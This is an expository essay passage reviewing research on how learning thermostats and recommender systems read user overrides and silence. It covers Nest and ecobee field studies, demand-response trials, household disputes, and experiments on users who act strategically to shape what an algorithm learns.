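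The researchers asked everyone to look at their current schedule, and five found that the Nest was not doing what they had thought. The software developer who had walked past the sensor now used Away mode when he left for the weekend, but he had never changed its temperature from 27 °C. He usually set the thermostat to 29 °C when the house was empty, so Away mode cooled it more than usual. In another home, a woman said that the Nest knew what temperature she and her husband liked at various times of day. Her husband then discovered that one of their two Nests had no schedule, although its learning was switched on.

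The same paper includes a diary study of 16 people with ordinary thermostats. One woman normally turned the heating up from 18 to 21 °C when she came home, but once forgot for two days in a row. She didn't notice the lower setting until her husband remarked on the cold, so she hadn't overridden it.

Interviews like these can show that a workaround exists and what the person hoped to achieve by it, which thermostat logs don't record. They are much weaker evidence of how common it is. One household in 19 is 5%, but even for a random sample of buyers, the 95% confidence interval would run from below 1% to 26%. This sample was not random, and technically skilled people who post about their thermostats are probably more likely than others to experiment with them. The evidence also varies in quality. The developer wrote about Auto-Away in his diary at the time, while the man who rationed his changes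 described them in an interview.

### Three thermostats and a changing price

Researchers have to give different households different designs to find out whether a different design would change people's behaviour. Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, did this in 30 British homes over four weeks. They gave each household £100, subtracted the cost of its heating every day, and let it keep whatever was left. The price of heating changed every half hour and ranged from 5p to 35p.

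Ten households had a manual thermostat, with sliders for choosing how the temperature should change with the price. The other 20 had thermostats that learned this from their adjustments. In the "indirect" design, the thermostat heated to the temperature the resident entered, held it for an hour, and then went back to the setting it had learned for the current price. In the "direct" design, pressing the plus button gave the algorithm one piece of noisy evidence about what the resident liked, rather than setting the temperature. The screen then showed the temperature the algorithm had chosen, which might be the same as before.

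A simplified version shows why. Suppose the learner's estimate is the average of the inputs it has received, the screen rounds that estimate to the nearest half degree, and each press counts as a request for half a degree more than the current estimate. If five earlier inputs average 19 °C, the first press raises the estimate by a sixth of half a degree, to 19.08 °C, and the next three raise it to 19.15, 19.22 and 19.27 °C. The screen changes to 19.5 °C only on the fourth press. After 20 earlier inputs with the same average, that change would take 14 presses.

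One user of the direct design, an antiques dealer, found that she needed about four presses for half a degree. She could see the estimated cost change with each press, so she guessed that the thermostat was moving in tenths of a degree.

Treating inputs as noisy makes sense if they vary by chance around what the person wants. But this resident pressed again because the previous press had not changed the number on the screen. In the simplified version, the learner would now have nine observations. The last four reflect a single new decision, which the resident repeated three times because the algorithm was slow to adjust.

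Households with the manual thermostat changed the temperature from the main screen 37 times on average, compared with 13 times for the direct design and 19 for the indirect one. Alan and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the designs in how people used them, the temperatures they chose or how much they saved. But the study could have missed quite a large effect, because each group had only ten homes and use varied widely within groups. The difference in average changes between the manual and direct designs has a standard error of about 17.

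### Mistaken theories of the learner

Alan and colleagues interviewed 26 of the households and asked those with learning thermostats what the system was learning. Most of those with an opinion correctly said that it was matching temperatures to prices. Others thought it was learning the times and days when they made changes. This mistake was more common with the indirect design, and technical training didn't prevent it. Two computer science doctoral students with the indirect design made it, while an antiques dealer with the direct design understood what her thermostat was learning.

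Like Kempton's informants, who had theories about how a furnace works, these people had theories about how the thermostat learns, and such theories can also change what an action means. Suppose a resident believes the thermostat learns which temperature they want at each time of day, so they enter 21 °C at seven every morning to teach it. If the price at seven is usually 30p, the algorithm will instead learn that they are willing to pay 30p for 21 °C, and will heat the house to 21 °C whenever the price is 30p, at any hour.

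The thermostat's model could be inadequate even for people who understood how it learned. The antiques dealer sometimes came home to a house that was far too hot, and blamed what the thermostat had learned about prices. Another participant understood that it was following prices but wanted the house cooler at night, which it could not learn because it didn't take the time of day into account.

Nest owners found it hard to work out what their actions had taught the thermostat. One of Yang and Newman's participants thought Auto-Away had stopped coming on because he had told it too often that he was still at home. Months later he decided the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. The man who had rationed his changes later deleted some temporary settings, after which the Nest seemed to stop learning. He never found out why and assumed it was his own fault. Neither man could test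 his theory except by changing something and waiting.

People may even see a difference where the algorithm has not changed. In a six-week trial in 2014, Nest Labs told all participants that they were getting a new version of Auto-Schedule, but gave half of them the old one. When it later asked the participants with the old version which they preferred, 36% chose the "new" one, 14% chose the previous one, and 50% had no preference. In the group that really had the new version, 46% preferred it. Most of the apparent preference for the new algorithm would therefore have existed without any change to the algorithm.

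### Bathwater, a fridge and a price gauge

People also work around controllers that don't try to learn what they want. Jensen, Kjeldskov and Skov (2018), in *Assisted Shifting of Electricity Use*, followed eight Danish households for 6 to 18 months while a system called HeatDial controlled their heat pumps. Each household entered a preferred temperature and the lowest and highest temperatures it would accept. HeatDial ran the pump when electricity was cheap, as long as the house stayed within those limits.

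One family sometimes ran short of hot water on Sunday mornings, when they bathed their four small children. The father found that turning the preferred temperature up high a couple of hours beforehand kept the pump running and heated enough water. In another home, a man who wanted the house to warm up faster sometimes put a temperature sensor in the fridge.

HeatDial drew no conclusions about preferences from any of this. A learning system with the same data could have inferred that the first family liked a hot house on Sunday mornings. The sensor in the fridge would have caused a more basic problem, because a learner can't interpret anything else the resident did without knowing how cold the room was.

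Even the limits people entered did not reliably show which temperatures they could tolerate. Most households narrowed their range over time, although they had felt no uncomfortable temperature swings. Some said they had picked the numbers more or less at random, because changing them made no difference they could feel. One family kept its minimum high partly as a precaution, because its underfloor heating took a day or two to recover and the family had no faster way to warm the house.

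A more recent British study, *In pursuit of thermal comfort* (Vasalou, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), examined how people found the time to train a learner. The researchers gave 11 households a system called Squid for two to three weeks in early 2023. Squid controlled one radiator and, like the thermostats in Alan and colleagues' study, learned how to trade warmth against price. It divided the week into five kinds of period and needed four or five inputs in each, at different prices, or about 25 in total.

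Residents could train Squid for a given period only during that period, so they had to be at home, awake and free at the time. One woman, who left for the office at 6:45, set her "morning" to end before then so that she could enter a temperature for the working day while still at home. A father missed the morning period because of the school run, and did some of his training late in the evening when his son was in bed. Three of the main users adjusted Squid according to how they felt, mostly turning it up when they were cold. In each case, the data depended on when residents found it convenient or necessary to adjust Squid, so the periods with the most training were not always the ones that mattered most to the household.

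Ten of the 12 main users kept Squid close to the temperatures they already liked, so it could change the temperature only slightly in response to prices. They also had little reason to respond themselves, because the prices on the screen came from 2019 and had no effect on their bills. The study therefore provides little evidence of what people would do if they were paying those prices.

Squid displayed what it had inferred about each person's attitude to price on a gauge. In effect, it fitted a straight line:

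target temperature = preferred temperature − sensitivity × price

Someone who chooses 22 °C at 5p and 19 °C at 35p has a sensitivity of 0.1 degrees per penny. Someone who chooses 17 °C has a sensitivity of zero if they do so at both prices, although their home is always cooler and cheaper to heat. Sensitivity measures how far a person changes the temperature when the price changes, and people who already economize may be unable to lower it further when the price rises.

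Two participants objected to the gauge's reading of their price sensitivity. One woman lived frugally and generally kept her house cool. She chose a low temperature one evening when the price was also low, and was startled to see the gauge swing to low price sensitivity. A man with a similar reading protested that he was always looking for offers and promotions. Throughout the study he had adjusted the temperature for comfort, especially his partner's, so the gauge may have been measuring how warm she liked the room.

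## What an override reveals and what silence hides

The researchers who visited these homes could ask people why they had changed the temperature, but a thermostat's software has only a log of overrides and the long stretches between them. Records from thousands of homes give fair support, with some important exceptions, to the assumption that people override when they are uncomfortable. Leaving the thermostat alone is a poor sign that people are content, although the simplest reading of the log assumes that they are.

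### Two randomized trials in California

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) analysed two trials in which 1,385 California households volunteered and a random half were offered a free smart thermostat. The others kept the thermostat they had. Residents programmed the new device's schedule themselves, could change the temperature from the wall or a phone, and saw how their settings compared with those of similar households. Because the device did not learn its schedule from overrides, residents had little reason to override it to influence what it would do later.

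Households that accept a free thermostat may differ from those that decline, so Brandon and colleagues compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, before and after it was made. Installers fitted the thermostat in 73% of the homes that received the offer, and the researchers scaled up the difference to allow for the homes that never got the device. They had 18 months of meter readings, including more than 16 million hourly records of electricity use.

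| | Estimated change in use | 95% interval | Saving predicted by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −0.09% | −3.9% to +3.7% | 1.3% |
| Natural gas | +1.7% | −2.2% to +5.6% | 4.0% |

The intervals follow from the standard errors that Brandon and colleagues report. The interval for gas excludes the predicted saving, but the interval for electricity includes it, even though the paper's text says the electricity estimate rejects the prediction. The trials are good evidence against savings of 5% or 10% of a home's energy, but they can't show whether the thermostats saved 1% of its electricity.

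Other thermostats may do better. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* (Kelsven and Weber, 2016) reports significant average savings in a pilot that put Nest thermostats in 176 homes with heat pumps, though the pilot had no randomized control group. In eight homes with usable meter data, the heat pump's average running cycle lengthened from 14 to 30 minutes. Some of the savings may have come from running the equipment more efficiently, which doesn't depend on what residents do with the dial.

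### Thrifty schedules and comfortable overrides

To find out why the California thermostats saved so little energy, Brandon and colleagues examined almost four million system events from 372 of the homes. The schedules were energy-efficient, averaging 17.8 °C for heating and 26 °C for cooling. But residents overrode them 1.7 times a day on average, usually to a temperature that used more energy. The researchers concluded that people had planned to save energy but undid the savings when they felt uncomfortable.

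They supported this by sorting the Northern California households by how each used the device. Those that programmed more temperature changes than the median household used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less. The tenth that overrode most often used about 32% more. The savings engineers had predicted therefore did appear among households that behaved as the engineers had assumed.

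This comparison is weak because households sorted themselves into the groups. Someone who programs a detailed schedule may also close the curtains and wear a sweater. Brandon and colleagues warn against reading the comparison as causal, and their own results show signs of this problem. Households whose use of the device they could not classify used about 12% more gas than the control group, and these included 143 homes where nobody had installed the device. The researchers also had no thermostat records from the control homes, where people may have given up savings just as often by turning up an ordinary dial. The randomized comparison establishes that the average effect was small. It is plausible that overrides were the reason, but the trials did not test this.

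These homes pose a further problem for a learner because the schedule and the override come from the same household but conflict. A resident might schedule 18 °C in October to save on gas, then turn the heating up to 20 °C on a cold January evening. A system that learned only from overrides would raise the schedule to 20 °C and ignore the resident's wish to save money, while one that kept to the schedule would ignore that the resident was cold.

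Some of the largest overrides involved no disagreement. A few households came home at a different time each day, so they sensibly programmed the timer to about 13 °C for the morning, which practically turned the heating off when they left, and overrode it when they returned. A learner that measured dissatisfaction by the size of the correction would wrongly rank these residents among the unhappiest in the data.

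### How long people take to object

Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, studied how quickly people correct a temperature they dislike. They used records from 27,764 thermostats made by the company ecobee, whose owners had agreed to share their data. Their main analysis covered about 1,400 homes with one resident, and the full dataset gave similar results. For each manual change made within two hours of the previous change, while sensors indicated that someone was home, they recorded the delay and the size of the correction. For people who turned the heating up, they fitted this curve:

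median delay in hours = 0.58 × e^(−0.074 × size of correction in °F)

On this curve, the median delay is 30 minutes for a correction of 2 °F (about 1 °C) and 19 minutes for one of 8 °F (about 4.5 °C). People who wanted a bigger change acted sooner, as we would expect if discomfort drives overrides.

The curve describes the size of the person's correction, though, not the size of the thermostat's change. Someone who holds Kempton's valve theory and turns the dial far past the temperature they want would seem more uncomfortable than they were. More than half of the manual changes replaced a setting the same user had chosen earlier, so those were not objections to the automation. About 42% of the manual changes reduced energy use, which fits poorly with Kane and Sharma's simplifying assumption that people made them for comfort.

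For interpreting silence, the main limitation is that the analysis includes only people who did override, and did so within two hours. It can show how fast they were, but not how many others disliked the temperature and did nothing. An illustrative calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that everyone who dislikes a setting would eventually override it, and that their chance of doing so is the same in every minute. The delays then follow an exponential curve. If *m* is the median delay, the share of objectors who have acted by time *t* is

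1 − 2^(−t/m)

| How long the change lasts | Share who override, if the median delay is 30 minutes | Share who override, if the median delay is 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 29% | 8% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 94% | 50% |
| 4 hours | more than 99% | 75% |

If the people who would eventually override a change take a median of two hours to do so, only 29% of them will override a change that lasts one hour. The other 71% look satisfied because the change ended before they acted.

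Now suppose that 40 of 100 households dislike the setting. After an hour, about 12 have overridden it. Of the 88 silent households, 28 (32%) dislike the setting. An hour of silence should therefore lower a learner's estimate of the probability that a household dislikes the setting from 40% to 32%. The Adaptive House, by contrast, counted each uncorrected trial of a dimmer light as having caused no discomfort.

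Repetition helps if people have a fresh chance to object each time. After ten silent one-hour trials, the estimated share of silent households that are unhappy would fall to about 2%. But suppose that 20 of the 40 unhappy households would never touch the thermostat, because they think the setting is out of their hands or find a blanket easier. Then the share could not fall below 25%, however many trials the learner runs, because those 20 would stay silent along with the 60 households that like the temperature. The log would look the same for both groups.

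Assuming a constant chance of an override probably overstates how much the learner can infer from early silence. A Northeastern University dissertation, *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, concludes that discomfort builds up before people act, and that routine also matters. If the chance of an override rises in proportion to elapsed time, a median delay of two hours means only 16% of objectors act in the first hour.

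### Silence when a utility changes the temperature

Electricity companies run something close to this experiment in demand response programmes, where they change participating households' thermostats for a few hours when demand is high and residents can override the change. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) reports that users overrode 35% of events. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* reports that about 15% of participants in a Southern California programme with 403 thermostats used an override to leave an event. The two rates don't contradict each other, because such programmes differ in weather, in how far they move the temperature and in who signs up. But a learner that took either rate as the normal share of people who object would badly misjudge the other group.

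The evidence on duration is also mixed. Kane and Sharma cite a utility pilot in Massachusetts in which 10% of participants overrode or opted out of a three-hour event, and up to 30% did so in an eight-hour one. Many of those silent after three hours would apparently have objected if the event had continued. In the Southern California programme, however, the share was similar whatever the event's length. Perhaps those who were going to object did so early, in which case the silence of the rest is stronger evidence that they accepted the event than it was in Massachusetts.

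Participants may also have a financial reason to stay silent. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (Pathak, Kang and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who override a demand response event forfeit the incentive for taking part. A household that puts up with 26 °C for a payment has shown that it prefers 26 °C with the money to 24 °C without it. If a learner records only the temperature, it may impose 26 °C on an afternoon when there is no payment.

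*Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covers about 5,000 American households, finds that earlier overrides and earlier exposure to events also influence whether people override. A household in its first event can therefore respond differently from one in its twentieth, even at the same temperature on the same kind of day.

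Silence can be mistaken for consent even before an energy-saving event begins. Ecobee owners use a slider to set how far the thermostat may move the temperature during these events. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) examined the slider settings of 15,379 homes and described about 80% of users as comfortable with changes of 2 °F or more. But the slider is set to level 4 of 5 by default, so some of these users may never have considered how much change they would accept.

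### Disputes that leave no override

A log usually records that someone changed the temperature, but not who did it or what the others thought. In *Thermostat wars*, Sintov, White and Walpole (2019) used diaries to study what happens between the people in a home. Every night for two weeks in autumn, they asked 112 people in Columbus, Ohio, each from a different household, whether anyone had adjusted the thermostat and whether the household had discussed the temperature. Participants completed 1,413 of the 1,568 possible daily entries.

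Participants reported adjusting the thermostat on 353 days. They also described 55 discussions in which everyone agreed from the start, 58 that began in disagreement and ended in a compromise, and 31 unresolved conflicts. After allowing for whether anyone was uncomfortable, the odds of an adjustment on a day with a conflict were about a quarter of the odds on other days. The researchers had predicted more adjustments on conflict days. Agreements and compromises each more than doubled the odds.

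Compromise and disagreement can both mislead a learner. Suppose one partner wants 19 °C, the other wants 23 °C, and they settle on 21 °C. The override records a compromise, so if one of them goes away for a week, 21 °C will be wrong for the other. If they argue and reach no agreement, there may be no override, and a learner that treats silence as satisfaction will wrongly conclude that both are happy with the current temperature.

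The silence may also hide some people's discomfort more than others'. Over the two weeks, women in the study reported an average of 0.77 uncomfortable days, compared with 0.21 for men, and were less likely to report agreements and compromises. Sintov and colleagues suggest that partners may give in to men more readily, but they heard from only one person in each home and did not record who started a discussion. Thirty-one conflicts are also too few to measure the effect precisely. The study provides reasonable evidence that disputes can suppress overrides, but only weakly indicates how often this happens in other homes, especially since its participants were older and richer than average.

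### Is an override the most reliable signal?

A designer could accept all this and still argue that overrides are the best evidence available. An override takes some effort, and people make it while feeling the temperature they want to change. A schedule is a guess about a future evening, and a survey answer depends on memory. Silence requires no action, so it could mean almost anything.

The best support for this argument comes from a randomized trial in Ontario, reported in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied 2,133 ecobee thermostats whose owners paid more for electricity in the afternoon. Ecobee encouraged a random group of these owners to turn on a feature that let the house get warmer while the price was high. To see what led to overrides, the researchers measured discomfort as the gap between the room's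 temperature and the household's usual setting for that hour, counting it only when a sensor detected movement. In data from the summer before the trial, discomfort was fairly low in the hours before an override, rose steeply just before it, and fell slowly afterwards.

Part of that rise is built into the measure, because measured discomfort jumps from zero to the full gap when someone walks into a hot house. But these residents were usually too hot when they turned the temperature down. The indoor temperature climbed steadily before overrides, and Blonz and colleagues found that people coming home could not account for all the overrides. Overrides were more than twice as common on days above 27 °C as on days that stayed below 21 °C.

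This analysis starts from the overrides and looks back, so it can't show whether residents turned the thermostat down whenever they were too hot. To know that, we would need to count how many of all the uncomfortable hours ended in an override. Residents overrode on only about 5% of summer days, and 484 of the 2,133 households never did in the periods studied. Blonz and colleagues take this as a sign that people were willing to accept slight discomfort in return for savings. That may be right, but the feature raised discomfort by only about 0.1 °C on average during the expensive hours, so most people may have had nothing to object to.

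Pathak and colleagues collected more direct evidence of people's reasons. They sent surveys to the phones of adults in 20 American homes, both at random times and just after someone had changed the thermostat. Of the 220 answers that gave a motive, 118 (54%) described a reaction to discomfort, and 47% gave at least one reason that was not about temperature. Nineteen involved another person, and one answer was "Wife". These motives also covered actions such as opening a window or changing clothes, so the percentages for thermostat overrides alone may be different. Although the surveys were designed to take less than ten seconds, more than half of the 528 responses gave no motive. Asking people at the right moment can therefore reveal reasons for some overrides that a log doesn't record, but many remain unexplained.

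Overrides are probably the most reliable signal in an ordinary thermostat log, as long as a learner draws only limited conclusions from them. An override is good evidence that someone wanted the room warmer or cooler at that moment, but weaker evidence of the exact temperature they wanted. On its own, it says little about whether the rest of the household agreed or whether the person will want the same thing tomorrow. A learner that trusts overrides can also still be wrong about most of the day, because it has to assume what silence means in the hours without them.

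Simulations can hide these weaknesses. *CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes software for testing building controllers on simulated homes, including residents who override the thermostat. To model these residents, the developers kept only data from homes where people raised the temperature more often when the room was cold. They did this because an earlier study had found no link between such changes and any measured condition, indoors or outdoors, for 7 of its 20 occupants. As a result, a controller can do well with the simulated residents without being tested on anyone like those seven.

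## Users who act in order to change what the system learns

CityLearn's simulated residents react to room temperature. Some real residents also think about what the thermostat will learn from their reaction. The Nest owner who limited himself to three changes a day was a strategic user, because he made only the changes he was willing to have the thermostat repeat.

People can adapt to a system without trying to teach it anything. A resident might come home at six because the heating forecast means the house will be warm then, or might do so strategically, to keep the forecast predicting six. The log looks the same in either case. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment on adaptation without teaching, in which 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two. An AI predicted their choices, and after each of five rounds they saw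 the prediction, their own choice and the result. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, its accuracy rose only because people changed their choices. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same.

### A game between a user and a platform

Cen and colleagues treat the relationship between a person and a learning system, which they call a platform, as a repeated game. The platform moves first by committing to an algorithm and a list of user models, which describe the kinds of people it might be dealing with. The user then chooses a way of behaving. In every round the platform makes an offer, the user responds, and each receives a payoff. The platform then uses Bayes' rule to adjust the weight it gives each user model:

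new weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to the user's response

A naive user picks whatever response pays best in the current round and would do the same under any algorithm. A strategic user works out what the platform would end up believing after each possible way of behaving, and what it would then offer. The user chooses the behaviour with the highest value of

average payoff from the offers the platform settles on − λ × distance from naive behaviour

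The number λ measures how burdensome it is to act against one's immediate wishes. If λ is high enough, a strategic user will behave naively.

The formula ignores how long the platform takes to settle, so waiting a month before using new data would not remove users' incentive to influence the platform. It might if users cared mainly about the next few days. The model also assumes that users know exactly how the algorithm works, which the Nest owners did not. Cen and colleagues say that imperfect knowledge would only worsen the problems they identify, but they did not analyse that case.

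Their main example is a service that recommends horror films and comedies. Suppose it has ten of each, and a user likes eight of the horror films and four of the comedies. The service has three models of the user: someone who clicks only on horror, only on comedies, or on both. In each model, the user clicks on 80% of the films that interest them.

A naive user clicks on every film they like. The first click on a horror film rules out the comedy model, and the first click on a comedy rules out the horror model. This leaves the model in which the user likes everything, so the service recommends all 20 films equally often. The user then clicks on 12 out of every 20 recommendations, or 60%.

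A strategic user ignores all the comedies, even the four they would enjoy. The horror model predicts with certainty that the user will ignore a comedy, while the model in which the user clicks on both genres gives this a 20% chance. Each ignored comedy therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the horror model by five, and after three the odds are 125 to 1. The service soon recommends almost nothing but horror, and the user clicks on 80% of what it offers.

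### When strategic behaviour helps the platform

If the service earns the same amount from every click, it gains as much as the user does. Cen and colleagues prove that when a platform uses a fixed algorithm and has the same payoffs as its user, it never does worse with a strategic user than with a naive one. They describe this strategic behaviour as a form of coordination. The service had no model of someone who likes most horror and some comedy, so the user pretended to be the nearest type that led to good recommendations.

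The result depends on how well the user's and the service's aims match. Suppose a click on a comedy earns the service three times as much as a click on a horror film. With a naive user, the service earns 0.4 from horror films and 0.6 from comedies per recommendation, for a total of 1.0. With a strategic user, who still gains from hiding an interest in comedies, it earns only 0.8.

### Data that mislead the next algorithm

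Even a platform that benefits from strategic behaviour can misjudge the effect of changing its algorithm. Suppose the film service considers a filter that hides toxic films. The filter would remove seven of the eight horror films the user likes and all six of the comedies they dislike, leaving three horror films and four comedies. The service's records show that the user clicks on only one of those three horror films and never clicks on comedies, so it would expect clicks to fall from 80% to 33% at best.

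But the user likes all four of the remaining comedies. If the service starts learning from scratch with the filter on, the strategic user will click only on comedies, be shown almost nothing else, and so click on nearly everything shown. The service would have rejected a change that suited both it and the user.

Cen and colleagues prove that this error can occur even when the platform's models can describe almost any behaviour. A tiny change in the algorithm can make a user switch strategies, and in some cases the platform's prediction is then nearly as wrong as possible. If users are naive, a platform with enough models can predict the effect of a reasonably well-behaved new algorithm as precisely as it likes. The proofs don't establish how often real users cause such failures.

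The same thing can happen with a thermostat. Suppose it moves its schedule part of the way towards each temperature a resident enters:

new schedule = old schedule + *a* × (input − old schedule)

The thermostat uses *a* = ¼. The schedule is set to 18 °C, and the resident wants 20 °C. A naive resident enters 20 °C, and the schedule moves to 18.5 °C. If they enter 20 °C every evening, the schedule will come within half a degree of that after five evenings. A strategic resident who knows the rule can move the schedule to 20 °C at once by entering 26 °C, because 20 is a quarter of the way from 18 to 26.

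The manufacturer then considers a faster learner, with *a* = ½, and another that copies whatever the resident enters. It tests both on the old logs.

| Learner | New schedule after an input of 20 °C | New schedule after an input of 26 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a quarter of the way | 18.5 °C | 20 °C |
| Moves halfway | 19 °C | 22 °C |
| Copies the input | 20 °C | 26 °C |

A faster learner is better for the naive resident, but the strategic resident's logged entries give the right schedule only under the algorithm that was running when they were made. If the manufacturer installs the new software without telling anyone, a strategic resident who enters 26 °C out of habit will get a schedule of 22 °C from the learner that moves halfway, or 26 °C from the one that copies. A resident who knows about the change will enter 22 °C for the first learner and 20 °C for the second. Both entries produce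 a schedule of 20 °C, which differs from the schedule predicted from the old logs.

Entering 26 °C would make the room too hot that evening, but the resident can avoid this by entering 20 °C a few minutes later. The schedule is already at 20 °C, so the second input does not change it. The log now shows that someone turned the heating up high and soon turned it down again. Kempton's informant Bill, who thought a higher setting heated a house faster, could have produced the same record.

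### When better user models make things worse

This resemblance also helps explain Cen and colleagues' surprising result that a platform can do worse after adding a more accurate user model. Suppose the manufacturer notices that many people set a high temperature and then turn it down. It adds a model of a resident who wants a short burst of heat, and the thermostat stops changing the schedule when this pattern occurs. The new model describes the strategic resident's inputs better than the old one did, but the resident's method of reaching 20 °C no longer works.

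The resident now has to find another way to bring the schedule to 20 °C. They could enter 22 °C and leave it there all evening, which moves the schedule to 19 °C. Doing the same the next evening moves it to 19.75 °C, and entering 20.75 °C on the third evening brings it to 20 °C. By then the resident has put up with three evenings that were too warm. If the manufacturer counts evenings with an override as failures, it now counts three failures instead of one.

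Cen and colleagues describe this as removing the user's means of strategizing. The user had relied on the platform misinterpreting them in a way that helped them. Once it stops, they may have to behave even less naturally to get what they want. If people's behaviour stayed the same, a richer set of models would normally do no harm, and Cen and colleagues assume this in their proof. The platform does worse because its users change their behaviour in response to the new models.

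### The music-player experiment

To test whether people behave strategically, researchers have to change what people believe about an algorithm without changing what it offers them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues did this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the results of 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme scores. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player chose the songs at random from a bank of popular tracks, so participants could not affect what they heard next.

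The experiment had two incentive conditions. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes.

The study also had three information conditions. In the first session, everyone was told to use the player as they would use a service like Spotify. Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The third group received no information about how the algorithm learned.

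People who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered most. The group with no information fell in between. The paper's abstract reports a ratio of 1.9 between the first two groups, but these averages give about 1.8.

Participants who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. They also spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to provide the algorithm with more feedback, whereas a naive listener would stay with a song they enjoyed.

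Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Telling people that an algorithm pays attention to likes comes close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation is the effect of expecting recommendations. Each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose, and neither version mentioned which actions the algorithm tracked. Participants would have found it hard to guess that the researchers hoped for more skips and more clicks on the player's other controls, but both increased.

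Cen and colleagues also point out that people changed behaviour the instructions had not mentioned. Those who read about listening time gave about three fewer likes and dislikes than the group with no information. This is good evidence that people were acting on a theory of how the algorithm learned. They mention a similar effect on how much listening time varied among people who read about likes, but it was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06).

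Cen and colleagues' argument from age is weaker. Among people who expected recommendations, the increase in quick skips was larger for those under 35, while older people seemed to rely more on likes and other controls. Only the difference in skips was statistically significant. Cen and colleagues think a demand effect is unlikely to vary with age in this way, but younger and older people might have different ideas about how to please a researcher.

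If people use information about an algorithm to get better recommendations, it should most affect those who expect to receive some. However, Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. People who expected no recommendations may have been following habits formed on Spotify, or taken the description of the algorithm as an instruction. The experiment provides strong evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change behaviour, and good evidence that expecting recommendations does too. It is less clear that people combine their beliefs with that expectation, as the model of a strategic user requires.

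After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers ten times and the share it classed as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across runs. The study did not test whether anyone's efforts improved their recommendations.

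Some people said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones. Others said they used private browsing or kept several YouTube accounts. One person tried not to link accounts with other people, whose tastes might "poison" the algorithm. The professor who entered his Nest's schedule by hand had a similar reason: he wanted to stop it from learning from his family.

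Such behaviour makes common measures of success harder to interpret. If likes increase after a platform introduces a new algorithm, people may prefer its recommendations, or they may be liking posts more often to correct them. The platform could instead rely on a signal that seems less deliberate, such as how long people look at each post. But once users find out, they can change how they scroll, and Cen and colleagues warn that the platform and its users can end up repeatedly trying to outwit each other, which erodes trust.

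### Rejecting money to train an AI

The music-player participants gave up only a few minutes of pleasant listening, but Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people would give up money to influence what a machine learned. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about the money from that round would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

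In the first experiment, 213 people played 24 rounds each and received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The instructions said that half the offers came from another person and half from an AI. About half the participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would play against in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did (p = 0.01), but the two groups rejected higher offers at about the same rate.

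Rejecting unfair offers could have been a sensible investment, because bonuses would be three times higher in the later session. A second experiment therefore added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. The 107 people in this group also rejected more unfair offers than the 101 people in the control group. Their rejection rate did not differ significantly from that of the 127 people training an AI for themselves.

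A strategic user can be unselfish. People who reject $2 so that a machine will treat strangers fairly are acting to change what it learns. But they gave up very little. Participants received 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round, so a $3 offer was worth 15 cents if its round was chosen. With 24 rounds, rejecting it cost an average of about 0.6 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if more money were at stake.

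The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a message that the AI was learning from the offer. This was meant as a reminder, but it could also have made people feel watched, which can change behaviour by itself. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants learned that a member of the research team would review how they used an AI's advice. Their pay did not depend on the review, but when the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its recommendation less often (down 6.9 percentage points from 79%). Participants in the ultimatum game could similarly have changed their offers if they felt watched by someone who admires fairness. The control group saw no webcam, so the experiments can't rule this out.

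Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five experiments with the same game and found the same shift towards rejecting unfair offers. They then invited people back to play and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before continued to reject more unfair offers. Since these later choices could not train the AI, the researchers concluded that the behaviour had become a habit.

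This persistence makes it harder to collect uncontaminated data. Suppose a thermostat company switches off learning for a month to find out what temperatures people choose when their choices don't train the thermostat. A resident who is used to entering 26 °C to get 20 °C may still exaggerate for the first few weeks. We can't infer from the ultimatum-game result how long such a habit would last in a home, where the resident would soon have a reason to stop because the room would actually reach 26 °C.

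The persistence also raises doubts about how much people were thinking about the AI. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool said participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The experiment might simply have brought out a tendency to reject offers that felt unfair.

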